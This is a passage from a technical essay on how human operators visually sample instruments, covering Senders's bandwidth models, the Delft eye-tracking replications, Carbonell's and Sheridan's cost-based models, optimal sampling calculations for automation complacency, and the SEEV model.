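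Another way to understand the theorem is to count the numbers needed to describe a signal, which is about 2W per second for a signal of bandwidth W. A look that gives only the pointer's position supplies one of these numbers, so the observer needs 2W looks per second. If the observer can also see the pointer's speed and direction, each look supplies two numbers and W looks per second are enough. Lawrence Fogel published this extension in 1955. For the 0.48 Hz pointer, it halves the required rate to about one look every 2.1 seconds.

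The theorem assumes the looks are evenly spaced and the readings exact. It also reconstructs the signal between two looks from readings taken both before and after the gap. That works for a recording, but someone watching a dial has to judge where the pointer is now from past looks alone.

### Senders's three models

In *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior*, Eisma, Hancock and de Winter (2020) distinguish three models in Senders's work, which they call periodic, random constrained and conditional.

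In the periodic model, the observer looks at each dial at regular intervals, 2W times per second. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, also estimated how long each look should last. People take longer to absorb more information, and a look yields more information when the pointer has a wide range and the observer must read it precisely. If A is the typical size of the pointer's movement and E is the typical reading error that the task allows (both as root mean squares), the duration of a look is

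D = K log₂(A/E) + C

where K is the time needed per bit of information, and C covers moving the eyes and the shortest possible look. The dial then takes up a share 2WD of the observer's time. With looks of 0.3 seconds, a 0.48 Hz dial takes up about 29%. A designer can add up these shares for a whole panel, and if the total is more than 1, one person cannot keep up with it.

A regular schedule rarely works for several dials at once, because eventually two of them need to be looked at simultaneously. The random constrained model therefore assumes that the observer picks the next dial at random, with a probability equal to that dial's share of the total bandwidth. For dials of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 Hz, the probabilities are 6.7%, 13.3%, 26.7% and 53.3%. The model also predicts how often the eyes will move between any two dials, since the chance of going from one to the other is the product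 of their probabilities. When the observer picks the same dial twice in a row, a camera records one long look instead of two. The recorded rate for a dial with probability p is therefore the true rate multiplied by 1 − p, so the shortfall is largest for the fastest dials.

Neither of these models takes account of what the observer sees. Senders thought this unrealistic, and compared the monitor to someone reading beside a swimming pool while a baby crawls on the grass. The reader will look up sooner if the baby was close to the water or heading towards it at the last look. In the conditional model, the observer likewise uses the last reading to decide when to look next.

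Senders and colleagues worked this out for a signal with normally distributed values. Let Y be the last reading, measured from the signal's mean, σ the signal's standard deviation, and L the limit that the observer is watching for. Let ρ be the correlation between the signal's value at one moment and its value τ seconds later. This starts at 1 and falls towards zero as the reading goes out of date. The best guess at the value after τ seconds is ρY, and the standard deviation of the error in that guess is σ√(1 − ρ²). The probability that the signal is then beyond the limit is

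P(τ) = 1 − Φ[(L − ρY) / (σ√(1 − ρ²))]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The observer looks again when P reaches the largest risk they are willing to accept.

Suppose a dial's signal contains all frequencies up to 0.48 Hz in equal strength, the limit is two standard deviations above the mean, and the acceptable risk is 1%. If the pointer was at its mean at the last look, the next look is due after 0.62 seconds. If it was three quarters of the way to the limit, the next look is due after 0.14 seconds. For a 0.03 Hz dial, both intervals are 16 times as long, at about 9.9 and 2.2 seconds. In this model, the sampling rate depends on the last reading as well as on bandwidth, which determines how quickly that reading goes out of date.

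If the limit is three standard deviations from the mean instead of two, the risk after a reading at the mean never rises above 0.13%, however long the observer waits. An observer who accepts a 1% risk therefore doesn't need to look again.

Senders and colleagues also tried a rule in which the observer looks again when the signal is most likely to be beyond the limit, which happens when ρ equals Y/L. For the pointer three quarters of the way to a limit of two standard deviations, this is after 0.42 seconds, three times as long as the 1% rule allows. Both rules are reasonable, so the "optimal" rate depends on what the observer is trying to achieve, even when the signal is fully specified.

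### Four dials and six dials

Senders's first experiment, which he published in 1964, had five undergraduates watching four dials with bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 Hz. The pointers moved unpredictably, and participants pressed a key whenever one crossed a threshold on either side. They did this for an hour a day for 30 days while a film camera recorded their eyes, and Senders analysed a three-minute sample from each hour. The glance rate for each dial rose almost in a straight line with its bandwidth:

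glance rate = 0.05 + 2.44W

The correlation was 0.98, and the slope was slightly steeper than the theorem's 2W. The result was still impressive with only five participants and four points on the line, because the theorem had predicted the slope as well as the direction of the relationship.

Later in the 1960s, Senders ran four similar experiments in which five high-school students watched six dials, after at least ten hours of training. The bandwidths were 0.03, 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.32 and 0.48 Hz, with slight variations in one experiment. Glance rate again rose in a nearly straight line (r = 0.99), but the line was much flatter:

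glance rate = 0.18 + 0.61W

The table compares this line with the theorem's two requirements.

| Bandwidth of dial (Hz) | Looks per second needed, reading position only (2W) | Looks per second needed, reading position and velocity (W) | Looks per second on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
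| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| All six | 2.40 | 1.20 | 1.81 |

By the 2W standard, the students looked at the slowest dial more than three times as often as necessary, and at the fastest about half as often as necessary. In Moray's terms, they were sceptical about the slow dials and complacent about the fast ones. By the W standard, they looked often enough at the fastest dial and too often at all the others. So whether they were complacent about the fastest dial depends on whether a person can read a pointer's velocity in a glance, which the theorem does not establish.

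Eisma and colleagues point out that reading velocity does not explain why the six-dial line was so much flatter than the four-dial line, since people could presumably read velocity in both experiments. The difference is more striking because both sets of dials have the same total bandwidth, 1.2 Hz, and so the same required rate under the 2W standard, 2.4 looks per second. On the fitted lines, the undergraduates made about 3.1 looks per second and the high-school students about 1.8.

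Differences in counting may account for part of this. The four-dial line gives the fastest dial slightly more than half of all looks. That can't happen if successive looks at the same dial count as one, because any two looks at that dial would then have a look elsewhere between them. Senders may have corrected those figures for hidden repeats, or the line may be a little too high at that end. In the six-dial experiments, an observer who followed the random constrained model and made 2.4 looks per second would appear on film to make about 1.75, which is close to the 1.8 on the fitted line. The total is therefore weak evidence that the students looked too little. But hidden repeats can't explain why the students looked at the slowest dial so often, and they can't fully explain the shortfall on the fastest.

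Senders's own explanation was that people become less sure of a dial's position after looking away, partly because the pointer may have moved and partly because they forget what they saw. They forget even if the pointer stands still, so very slow dials need more looks than the theorem prescribes, and the extra looks leave less time for fast dials. The fitted line is consistent with this account, since it predicts a look every five or six seconds even at a motionless dial. If the explanation is right, some of the apparent over-sampling was sensible given the limits of human memory, and a normative rate for people would have to include how fast they forget.

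### The replication with 86 observers

Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, at Delft University of Technology, were the first to repeat the six-dial experiment. They showed 86 students seven 90-second videos of six dials, with Senders's bandwidths in a different arrangement each time, and asked them to press the spacebar when any pointer crossed a dashed line. An eye tracker recorded the students' gaze 2,000 times per second, whereas Senders had worked from film at 12 frames per second. The researchers synchronised the gaze data with the videos, so they also knew what each dial was showing when a student looked at it.

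The glance rates were almost the same as Senders's, at about 0.20 + 0.64W. This was surprising because Senders had insisted that his theory applied only to experienced observers, who had to learn the bandwidths before they could match their looks to them. The Delft students had practised for 20 seconds on a single dial. Their slope rose only from 0.61 in the first video to 0.68 in the last, so they seem to have been responding to something they could see from the start.

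Where participants looked depended partly on the state of the pointer. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. They also looked more at fast-moving pointers, whether the pointer was approaching the threshold or leaving it. When a low-bandwidth pointer moved at about 40 degrees per second, participants looked at it about as much as they looked at the high-bandwidth pointers. This is good evidence for conditional sampling, which Senders had proposed but lacked the equipment to test.

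The layout of the dials also affected sampling. The slope was 1.00 when the two fastest dials were in the middle of the panel, but 0.44 when they were in opposite corners and the eyes had to travel further. It did not fall steadily across the arrangements in between. Participants looked at the fastest dial 0.55 times per second in the first arrangement and 0.43 times in the second, although its bandwidth was the same. Against a standard of 2W, the same people would appear more complacent in the second arrangement only because the dials were in different places. Later models, including one by Christopher Wickens, treat the effort of looking as a separate influence.

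Participants pressed the spacebar within half a second of about half the crossings (47.5% in the first video and 51.2% in the last). They probably noticed some of the others but responded too early or too late. Still, their only task was to watch six dials for a minute and a half, so people can miss many crossings without hours of boredom or trust in a machine.

### Looking without moving the eyes

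If people look at a dial because its pointer has started to move quickly, they must have noticed the movement before they looked. Senders had tried to prevent this by placing the dials 12 degrees apart and using fine pointers that would be hard to read out of the corner of the eye. But in 1955 he and two colleagues had found that people could distinguish dial settings 45 degrees apart almost perfectly, even when the dial was up to 40 degrees from their line of sight.

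In *Expectancy or Salience?*, Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) tested how much peripheral vision contributes. They showed 33 students the first minute of each of the seven Delft videos twice, once in full view and once through a circular window that followed their gaze. The window was 8.3 degrees across and each dial 5.3 degrees, so participants could see only the dial they were looking at, against a grey background.

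With peripheral vision blocked, the slope of glance rate against bandwidth fell from 0.47 to 0.095, so participants looked at the fast dials only slightly more often than the slow ones. Even the steepest individual slope (0.34) was below the full-view average. Participants detected 31.1% of crossings, down from 46.8%. They also spent longer on each dial and pressed the spacebar less often when nothing had crossed. Fast-moving pointers attracted almost no extra glances. Participants still looked more at pointers near the threshold, perhaps because they stayed on a dial once they saw a crossing was close.

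Much of the relationship that Senders found may therefore come from movement at the edge of vision, and only a smaller part from a learned sense of how often each dial needs checking. Participants did seem to learn something, because even through the window they shifted their attention towards the faster dials over each minute. They had little chance to learn more, since the arrangement changed with every video. Senders's first observers had 30 hours with their dials, and Eisma and colleagues accept that with enough practice people might rely more on what they have learned. The experiment doesn't show how a pilot with years on the same panel would perform behind such a window.

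These results create a measurement problem for any test of complacency that compares looks with a normative rate. An eye tracker records where the eyes point, but people also gather information through peripheral vision. A participant steering the target in MATB's tracking window may have some idea of what the gauges are doing without looking at them, and will appear to under-sample if the researcher counts only directed looks. The size of this error is hard to guess and probably depends on the display. Peripheral vision was good at picking up speed in the Delft experiments, but a MATB failure shifts the range in which a pointer moves, which may be much harder to notice peripherally.

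### Bandwidth as a benchmark for complacency

Senders and colleagues acknowledged that the main weakness of 2W as a standard is that most people who watch instruments do not need to reconstruct the signal. They "check-read", meaning they check only whether a value is within acceptable limits. The participants in the four-dial experiment did the same.

Their looks followed bandwidth anyway because the pointers all varied by the same amount and had equally distant limits. Under those conditions, a signal with twice the bandwidth is like the same recording played at double speed. It crosses its limit twice as often, so a person watching for crossings has good reason to look twice as often. Senders and colleagues acknowledged that looks would not have been proportional to bandwidth if the signals had varied by different amounts or had different limits. The straight line in the data is therefore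 no evidence that people look as often as reconstruction requires, or that they should.

Detecting a failure can require far fewer looks than reconstructing a gauge's signal. One look at each MATB gauge per ten-second detection window can be enough, however fast the pointer fluctuates. If each of the four gauges had a bandwidth of 0.2 Hz, the 2W standard would require four looks at each gauge in those ten seconds, or 16 in all. By that standard, a person who caught every failure with only four looks per window would count as complacent.

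Detecting a crossing can also require looking more often than the Nyquist rate. The Delft participants looked at the 0.03 Hz dial more than three times as often as that rate and still caught only 31% of its crossings, compared with at least 46% on every other dial. They had to respond within half a second of the crossing, and a look every four or five seconds will seldom fall within that window. A slow pointer also attracts little attention as it approaches the line. Anyone who looked at the Nyquist rate, once every 17 seconds, would have known the dial's general course quite well but probably missed nearly all of its crossings.

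The standard works even less well for automated systems, because good automation keeps a variable nearly still. If an autopilot holds an aircraft at a constant altitude, the altimeter's bandwidth is close to zero, and so is its Nyquist rate. A pilot who never checked it would count as eutactic, and one who glanced at it every few minutes would count as sceptical. But pilots check the altimeter because the autopilot might fail, and the altimeter's past movements contain almost no information about that. The standard can also set the sampling rate too high, because bandwidth measures the frequency of movements and ignores their size. An operator would have to check a rapidly trembling needle constantly, even if it stayed very close to its normal position and never came near a limit.

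The conditional model handles the trembling needle correctly, since a pointer that stays many standard deviations from its limit needs few looks or none. It gives the same answer for the altimeter, where that answer is dangerous. The model calculates the risk from the signal's normal variation, on the assumption that the signal will keep behaving as it has, which is no longer true after a failure.

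Bandwidth can't help decide whether the constant-reliability group in the 1993 experiment was complacent. The gauges moved in the same way however reliable the automation was, so the theorem gives the same sampling rate at every level of reliability. The dispute over complacency is about whether a more reliable machine deserves less attention, which the theorem doesn't take into account. Senders and colleagues also meant their theory for operators working at the limit of their capacity. They set aside operators with time to spare as harder to analyse and often less important in practice, but some of the people whom investigators call complacent were in that group.

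Finally, the theorem does not account for the harm of missing a change or the effort of looking. It requires the same number of looks at an engine temperature as at a cabin temperature if the two change equally fast. This is a serious problem when the observer cannot make all the required looks. The six dials call for 2.4 looks per second, but a person can make only two if each look takes about half a second, including the eye movement. The person then has to neglect some dial, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing which. A sensible choice would depend on how likely each dial is to go wrong before the next look and how much harm would follow if nobody noticed.

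## Sampling rates set by failure probability and cost

A person deciding whether to check an instrument can compare the loss that a look might prevent with the loss from looking, which is mostly whatever else the person could have done in that half-second. The look is worth taking if it prevents more loss on average than it causes. Jaime Carbonell, a researcher at the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, published a model of pilots based on this principle in 1966, and Thomas Sheridan published one for supervisors of automatic processes in 1970. Their models require an estimate of the harm if nobody sees a change, in addition to the speed at which the display can change, which is all the bandwidth models require.

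### Carbonell's queue of instruments

Carbonell started from the differences among cockpit instruments. The roll indicator moves quickly, but in some conditions a deviation matters little. The fuel gauge barely moves, but an unexpected change in it could be disastrous. During a landing, the altimeter both moves quickly and matters a great deal. *Human Visual Sampling Processes*, a report for NASA by Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969), describes how Carbonell's model combines speed with the consequences of a deviation. The model treats the instruments as customers in a queue that the pilot serves one at a time. An instrument rejoins the queue as soon as the pilot has looked at it, and its priority depends on the current risk of leaving it unobserved.

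Calculating that risk starts with a prediction of where the pointer is. If the pilot does nothing after a look, the best guess stays at the last reading, because a high-performance aircraft does not return to its old altitude or heading by itself. If the pilot corrects a deviation, the best guess moves back towards the desired value. Either way, the guess becomes less certain with time. Its variance t seconds after the look is

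σ²(t) = σ₀²[1 − ρ²(t) + Ht]

where σ₀² is the variance of the instrument's normal fluctuations, and ρ(t) is the correlation between fluctuations t seconds apart, which falls from 1 to zero. Senders's conditional model has the same expression without Ht. Carbonell added that term to make the variance keep growing, because the pilot gradually forgets the reading and the aircraft may have started a sustained drift.

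The extra term matters most for an instrument that normally stays well within its limits. Suppose the limits lie three standard deviations either side of the desired value, and the pointer was exactly on that value at the last look. Without Ht, the probability that it is now beyond a limit never exceeds 0.27%, so a 1% risk threshold alone would never prompt another look. Senders and colleagues therefore need a second rule in their conditional model, which has the observer look again, at the latest, once a new reading would be statistically independent of the old one. In Carbonell's model, the probability keeps growing. If H is 0.1 per second and ρ has fallen to zero, it is about 3% after ten seconds and 26% after a minute, which is high enough for the pilot to check even a steady altimeter again.

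The last step converts this probability into a risk. If P is the probability that an instrument is beyond its limit, and C is the cost of that happening, the risk of not looking is

C × P / (1 − P)

and the pilot looks at whichever instrument has the highest risk. The ordinary expected loss would be C × P. Dividing by 1 − P makes the risk grow without limit as P approaches 1, so the pilot eventually looks even at instruments with low costs. Suppose that exceeding the limit costs 10 on one instrument and 1 on another. By expected loss, the cheap instrument can never score more than 1, so the costly one takes priority whenever its probability is above 10%. By Carbonell's formula, the cheap instrument scores 19 when its probability reaches 95%, and the costly one then needs a probability of about 66% to take priority.

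This ensures that the pilot covers the whole panel, but it is not the same as minimising expected loss. Under the rule, the pilot also compares risks only when choosing where to look next, without planning a sequence of looks, so the total risk over a flight may not be the lowest possible. I would call the rule a sensible heuristic more than an optimum.

In an early computer version of the model, the simulated pilot ignored any instrument whose risk was below a minimum. If all the instruments were below it, he looked at none of them. The minimum had the same effect as a penalty for each look.

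### Three pilots in a simulator

Carbonell, Ward and Senders published a test of the model in 1968, and the NASA report gives the details. Three military pilots flew a landing approach on instruments in a Link trainer, a flight simulator. Electrodes recorded their eye movements while a computer stored the instrument readings.

In the recordings of the final approach, one pilot kept the needles for runway alignment and descent path much steadier than another did, with about a seventh of the signal power. The bandwidth model's predictions for the steadier pilot correlated negatively with his looks. Senders and colleagues inferred that the needles were steady because he was watching and correcting them closely. They concluded that where a pilot looks while flying by hand depends on how the instruments could move without control, rather than on how they are moving.

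Senders and colleagues also considered how closely people would watch the displays once an automatic system took over the controls. People might watch as closely as before, so that automation reduced their manual work but not their visual work. Or they might look only as often as the movement of the displays required. Senders and colleagues predicted the second, more than 20 years before the MATB experiments. Because good automation keeps displays steady, their prediction implies that people would look at automated systems much less. They did not say whether this would be wise.

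The researchers tested the queueing model on seven stretches of flight, including level flight with the start of a descent, a full turn, and the landing approach. In each, a simulated pilot made 240 looks of 0.4 seconds at the recorded signals, and the researchers compared each instrument's share of these looks with its share of the real pilot's looks. The average difference ranged from about 1 to 3.6 percentage points. During the turn, for example, one pilot gave 36.4% of his looks to pitch and roll and 12.1% to airspeed, while the model gave them 39.1% and 8.0%.

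The fit is impressive, but the researchers adjusted some of the model's values in trial runs. The costs, the danger thresholds and the growth of uncertainty first came from questionnaires, in which the pilots also drew curves of how their concern would rise towards "total panic" if an instrument stopped working. One pilot had erased his original costs for the landing approach and written in new ones, which distorted the results. The researchers could still read the original costs, which worked better. Another pilot first marked the rate-of-climb indicator as not applicable to one phase of the flight, and later gave it a cost. He hardly ever looked at it, and a cost of zero gave the best fit.

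Senders and colleagues suggested that the pilots' answers were less accurate because they had thought too much about a well-practised habit. That may be right, but if researchers choose the costs that best reproduce a pilot's looks, they can no longer use the model to judge whether those looks were adequate. If a pilot neglects an instrument out of carelessness, for example, the best-fitting cost for that instrument will be low, and the neglect will appear optimal.

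The test also doesn't measure whether the total amount of looking is adequate. The simulated pilot's 240 looks of 0.4 seconds filled all 96 seconds, so he was always looking at some instrument, and the model could be right or wrong only about how he divided his looks. Someone supervising automation could look at the panel far too rarely and still divide those few looks well. Senders and colleagues thought it was too early to use the model for design, and Eisma and colleagues write that it has received little attention since.

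### Sheridan's supervisor

Sheridan's model determines how long a supervisor should wait between looks at the input to a process. At each look, the supervisor reads the input, sets the controls as well as that reading allows, and leaves them until the next look. As the input changes, the settings suit it less and less. The best interval gives the highest average payoff after subtracting the cost of the looks.

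To find it, the supervisor has to value a look before knowing what it will show. Sheridan used preposterior analysis, a method from Bayesian decision theory. For every possible reading, the supervisor works out the best control setting and its payoff, then averages these payoffs, weighting each by the probability of its reading. The value of the look is this average minus the payoff the supervisor could expect with only the old reading. This value is close to zero immediately after a look and grows as the old reading goes out of date. Because it also depends on what the supervisor can do, a look is worth nothing if no possible reading would change the control settings, however likely a failure is.

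As a simple case, suppose the input is a random walk whose variance grows by D per second, the supervisor sets the control equal to each reading, and the loss per second is the squared difference between the two. The expected loss per second is Dt at t seconds after a look, so it averages DT/2 over an interval of T seconds between looks. If each look adds a loss of k, looking adds k/T per second. The total loss per second, DT/2 + k/T, is smallest when T = √(2k/D), so quadrupling k doubles the best interval.

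If the input fluctuates around a fixed mean rather than drifting without limit, the supervisor can always guess the mean, so the expected error eventually stops growing. This limits the benefit of a look. If the cost of a look exceeds that limit, the best policy is never to look.

*Supervisory sampling and control* reports an experiment with this kind of payoff, which combined the cost of sampling with the mean squared error. Participants predicted a randomly varying signal and chose when to sample it. Even with this well-defined payoff, they departed from the optimal strategy in several consistent ways. Tarald Kvålseth later proposed a variant of these sampling models. According to Eisma and colleagues, researchers have not evaluated his model or Sheridan's with eye-tracking equipment.

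### When the loss grows until someone looks

Neither Carbonell nor Sheridan dealt directly with a machine that works normally until it suddenly fails. The two short calculations below illustrate that case with invented numbers, and are useful mainly for showing how the best sampling rate changes as the machine becomes more reliable.

Let λ be the failure rate, meaning the number of failures per minute that the automation leaves to the operator. If malfunctions occur as often as before, raising the automation's reliability from 90% to 95% halves λ. Suppose that the loss from a failure grows by c per minute until the operator looks, that one look is enough to find and correct the failure, and that looks come at regular intervals of T minutes. A failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two looks, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average and costs cT/2. The total cost per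 minute is

λcT/2 + k/T

Longer intervals increase the first term and reduce the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives

T = √(2k/(λc))

With k = 1, c = 100 per minute and λ = 0.02 per minute (one failure every 50 minutes), the best interval between looks is 1 minute. Looks and undetected failures then each cost 1 per minute. If failures are ten times rarer, the best interval is 3.2 minutes, so the operator should still look about a third as often.

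In this illustration, the operator never misses a failure, because each failure lasts until the next look. But the average delay in finding it rises from 30 to 95 seconds when failures become ten times rarer. An experimenter measuring reaction times would see an optimal observer become slower as the machine became more reliable.

If an observer looks at random moments, the average delay in noticing a failure is the full average interval between looks, rather than half the interval as on a regular schedule. The best average interval is then √(k/(λc)), which is 42 seconds in the first example instead of a minute. An observer who can't keep to a schedule should therefore look about 40% more often than one who can, and will still take longer to notice failures.

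The square root applies only when the loss grows at a constant rate. Suppose the loss is instead bt² after t minutes, as it might be if an aircraft were accelerating away from its course. The average loss per failure is then bT²/3, and the best interval is the cube root of 3k/(2λb). With b = 75, this is again 1 minute when λ = 0.02, but making failures ten times rarer now lengthens it only to 2.2 minutes. The more steeply the loss accelerates, the less the best interval lengthens as failures become rarer.

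### When a failure is lost after a fixed time

A second illustration uses a fixed detection window w, like MATB's ten seconds. Let M be the cost of a miss. If looks come at random at a rate of r per second and any look during the window catches the failure, the share missed is exp(−rw), as before, and the total cost per second is

λM exp(−rw) + kr

Increasing r slightly saves λMw exp(−rw) for each unit of increase, and costs k. At the best rate these are equal, which gives

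share missed = k/(λMw)

r = ln(λMw/k)/w

If the operator is otherwise not looking at all, the chance that an occasional look finds a failure that can still be corrected is about λw. Catching the failure saves M, so the look saves about λMw on average. If λMw is less than k, even the first look costs more than it saves, and the best policy is never to look.

The table gives the optimum for w = 10 seconds, k = 1 and M = 100.

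| Failure rate λ (per second) | Failures per hour | Best average time between looks | Share of failures missed | Failures missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36 | 4.3 seconds | 10% | 3.6 |
| 0.005 | 18 | 6.2 seconds | 20% | 3.6 |
| 0.0025 | 9 | 10.9 seconds | 40% | 3.6 |
| 0.00125 | 4.5 | 45 seconds | 80% | 3.6 |
| 0.0005 | 1.8 | Never look | 100% | 1.8 |

An optimal observer looks less often at more reliable automation and misses a larger share of its failures. Judged by detection scores alone, the observer's performance would appear to fall from 90% to zero as the machine improved. This strengthens Moray and Inagaki's objection to inferring complacency from misses, because under these assumptions even an ideal observer of a very reliable machine misses most of its failures, rather than only some.

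The number of misses per hour is the same in the first four rows. Multiplying the failure rate λ by the optimal share of failures missed gives k/(Mw), which doesn't depend on λ. If the failure rate halves, the observer can look much less often but misses just as many failures per hour as before. Misses start to fall only once the machine is reliable enough that looking is no longer worthwhile. The total cost per second still falls, from 0.33 in the first row to 0.05 in the last, but until that point all of the saving comes from looking less often.

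The cost of a miss affects the share missed much more than it affects how often looks occur. When λ is 0.005, raising M from 100 to 1,000 cuts the share missed from 20% to 2% but shortens the average time between looks only from 6.2 to 2.6 seconds.

These costs also determine whether ignoring a reliable machine makes sense. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 hours and the failure is correctable for ten seconds. Reliably catching it requires a look every ten seconds, so looking is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than 360,000 looks, which would take 50 hours at half a second each. A missed fault in an office printer clearly costs less than that, but one that brings down an airliner could easily cost more. Never looking is therefore unlikely to be optimal for systems whose failures kill people, though both costs are hard to quantify (the later discussion of rational calibration returns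 to this).

The optimal sampling rate also depends on the window in which a failure can be corrected. If the window doubles to 20 seconds with M = 100 and λ = 0.005, the optimal observer looks every 8.7 seconds instead of every 6.2 and misses 10% of failures instead of 20%. If it shrinks below 2 seconds, looking is no longer worthwhile. Designers can therefore reduce both looking and misses by keeping failures correctable for longer, whereas telling operators to be more vigilant will not reduce both.

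### Regular looks and unreliable looks

The steady rise in misses depends on the looks being random. Suppose instead that the observer looks at regular intervals and always notices a failure. With one look per window, the observer catches everything, so there is no reason to look more often. At any longer interval T, the share missed is 1 − w/T, and the total cost per second is

λM − (λMw − k)/T

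The best policy is to look once per window if λMw is greater than k, and never to look if it is less. In the first case, shortening the interval always reduces the cost until there is one look per window. In the second, lengthening the interval always reduces the cost.

With the same numbers as in the table, a regular observer should look every ten seconds at any failure rate above 0.001 per second, and will miss no failures. Halving the rate from 0.005 to 0.0025 does not change this. At a rate just below 0.001, the observer should stop looking. Greater reliability therefore does not always justify gradually fewer looks and more misses. A person who could keep to a ten-second schedule without effort, and would notice every failure, could not use the table to justify a 40% miss rate.

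If the observer looks regularly but a single look can miss a failure, misses again rise as the machine becomes more reliable, but in steps. Suppose each look within the window has an independent 50% chance of revealing the failure. With λ = 0.005, the best policy is two looks per window, which misses 25% of failures. With λ = 0.0025, it is one look per window, which misses 50%. When λ is below 0.002, the observer should never look. The real optimum for MATB probably lies between the random and regular cases.

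In the random-look illustration, the optimal share of failures missed is inversely proportional to the failure rate, provided that looking is worthwhile. This prediction doesn't require knowing M or k. In the 1993 experiment, one half of the constant-reliability group had two failures per block to catch and the other had seven. If both halves had monitored optimally, the half with the more reliable automation should have missed 3.5 times as large a share, but the shares missed did not differ significantly.

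This is weak evidence against optimal monitoring, because the comparison included few failures and participants could learn little about the failure rate. But the detection scores provide no evidence that people watched the less reliable machine more closely. Under every cost model here, they should have done so unless one look per window was already enough to catch all of its failures.

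## Optimal looking when several tasks compete

In the single-task models, the analyst supplies the cost of a look, k. For someone with several things to watch, most of that cost comes from what they miss elsewhere while looking. Carbonell's model, which treats instruments as a queue, is based on this idea. As Eisma and colleagues explain, a pilot who looks at one instrument postpones looking at the others and accepts the risk that one of them passes its limit in the meantime. An analyst who can list every competing task can derive k from those tasks.

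### The last look at each task

Suppose a person can look a fixed number of times per second and has to divide those looks among several tasks. Moving a look from one task to another helps if it prevents more expected loss at the second task than it allows at the first. The division is optimal when no such move helps, which means the last look given to each task prevents the same expected loss. A task should get no looks if its first look would prevent less expected loss than the last look given to the others.

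In the single-task model with random looks and a fixed detection window, one extra look prevents an expected loss of

λMw exp(−rw)

Each task has its own λ, M, w and r. At the optimum, this quantity is the same for every task that gets any looks, and it is the k of the single-task model.

In this example, a person divides 0.3 looks per second between two tasks with ten-second windows. Failures are equally common on both tasks, but those on the first cause four times the loss. The marginal losses are equal when 4 exp(−10r₁) = exp(−10r₂), so r₁ must exceed r₂ by ln(4)/10, or about 0.14 looks per second. The table gives the best division for this total and for two smaller ones.

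| Looks per second in all | Looks per second at the costlier task | Share of its failures missed | Looks per second at the lesser task | Share of its failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 11% | 0.08 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 18% | 0.03 | 74% |
| 0.14 | 0.14 | 25% | 0 | 100% |

When the total falls from 0.3 to 0.2 looks per second, each task loses 0.05. That is 23% of the looks at the more important task but 62% of those at the less important one. The value of one more look rises by 65%. A busier person therefore has good reason to neglect the less important task, and may be right to stop looking at it altogether.

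Suppose the lesser task is automated, and an improvement halves its failures. With 0.3 looks per second in total, its best sampling rate falls from 0.08 to 0.05, and the optimal observer misses 63% of its failures instead of 45%. The number of misses per hour still falls by 29%, whereas it didn't change when k was fixed. It falls here because the observer moves some looks to the other task, where each further look is worth less, and this lowers k.

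Small errors in dividing looks between tasks add little to the total loss, even when the shortfall is easy to measure. Someone who gave the first task four times as many looks because they judged it four times as important would look at the lesser task 0.06 times per second and miss 55% of its failures. In Moray's terms this person is complacent about the lesser task, because their sampling rate is a quarter below the normative one, but the total loss is only about 2% above the minimum. An equal split would put the loss 25% above the minimum.

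Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as in the early MATB experiments. This is one of the more consistent findings about complacency, but an optimal observer would also check the automated task less often under those conditions. With nothing else to look at, k is close to zero and the observer should check the gauges constantly. When there are also a drifting target and two fuel tanks to watch, k is higher because each look at the gauges takes attention away from them.

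Competition for looks explains why people miss more under load, but not the gap between the constant-reliability and variable-reliability groups, since both had the same three tasks.

The equal-loss condition also requires each further look at a task to be worth less than the one before. This is true of random looks, but perfectly regular looks that never miss a failure are all worth the same until there is one per window. In the earlier example of a control room with 40 displays, the operator can look at only 20 of them once per window. If the displays differ at all in importance, the best policy is to look at the 20 most important once per window and never look at the rest, though an investigator would probably find that hard to accept if one of the unwatched displays showed a failure.

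### The SEEV model

Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed the best-known model of how people divide their looks in practice. It is called SEEV, after salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its usual form, the tendency to look at an area next is

P = s × Salience − f × Effort + x × Expectancy + v × Value

where s, f, x and v are weights. Salience is how much the area stands out from its background. Effort is the eye or head movement needed to reach it. Expectancy is how often something changes or happens there, for which analysts often use bandwidth. Value is how much it matters to notice those events, or what it costs to miss them.

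An optimal observer would use expectancy and value, since they roughly correspond to λ and M. Salience mostly describes a departure from the optimum. A flashing light draws the eye whether or not it means anything, and a serious failure may draw no looks if it changes a display only slightly.

It is harder to judge whether avoiding effort is optimal. Moving the eyes takes time, and an optimal observer would allow for that, but any further reluctance to move them is a departure from optimal looking. In the Delft experiment, participants looked at the slowest dial 0.13 times per second when it was in a corner and 0.25 times per second when it was in the middle. They detected 53% of crossings in the arrangement that required the least eye movement and 48% in the one that required the most. Saving time may justify some of the difference in looking rates, but the slowest dial hardly needed twice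 as many looks just because it lay between other dials.

The SEEV formula also differs from the cost models because it adds its terms, while they multiply the probability of a failure by its cost. Under SEEV, expectancy alone still draws looks to a display that changes constantly but has no consequences, even though its expected loss is zero and the cost models would therefore assign it no looks. *Models of gaze control for manipulation tasks* (2013) compared models of gaze during object handling and found that only those using both uncertainty and reward reproduced the timing of people's hand and eye movements.

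SEEV has fitted gaze data well, and Eisma and colleagues describe its experimental support as widespread. They cite a dissertation in which Michael Fleetwood manipulated all four factors in three experiments, each with five participants who watched four dials, as in Senders's first study. Fleetwood varied the bandwidths, awarded different points for detections on different dials, made some dials flash, and imposed a delay before a new dial became visible. Each change affected how long people looked. In *N-SEEV*, Steelman, McCarley and colleagues (2009) extended the model to predict how many eye movements a person makes before noticing a new signal. They reported that it closely fit pilots' scanning and noticing times in preliminary tests. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) built SEEV into a NASA program that simulates operators, where it determines what the simulated person looks at.

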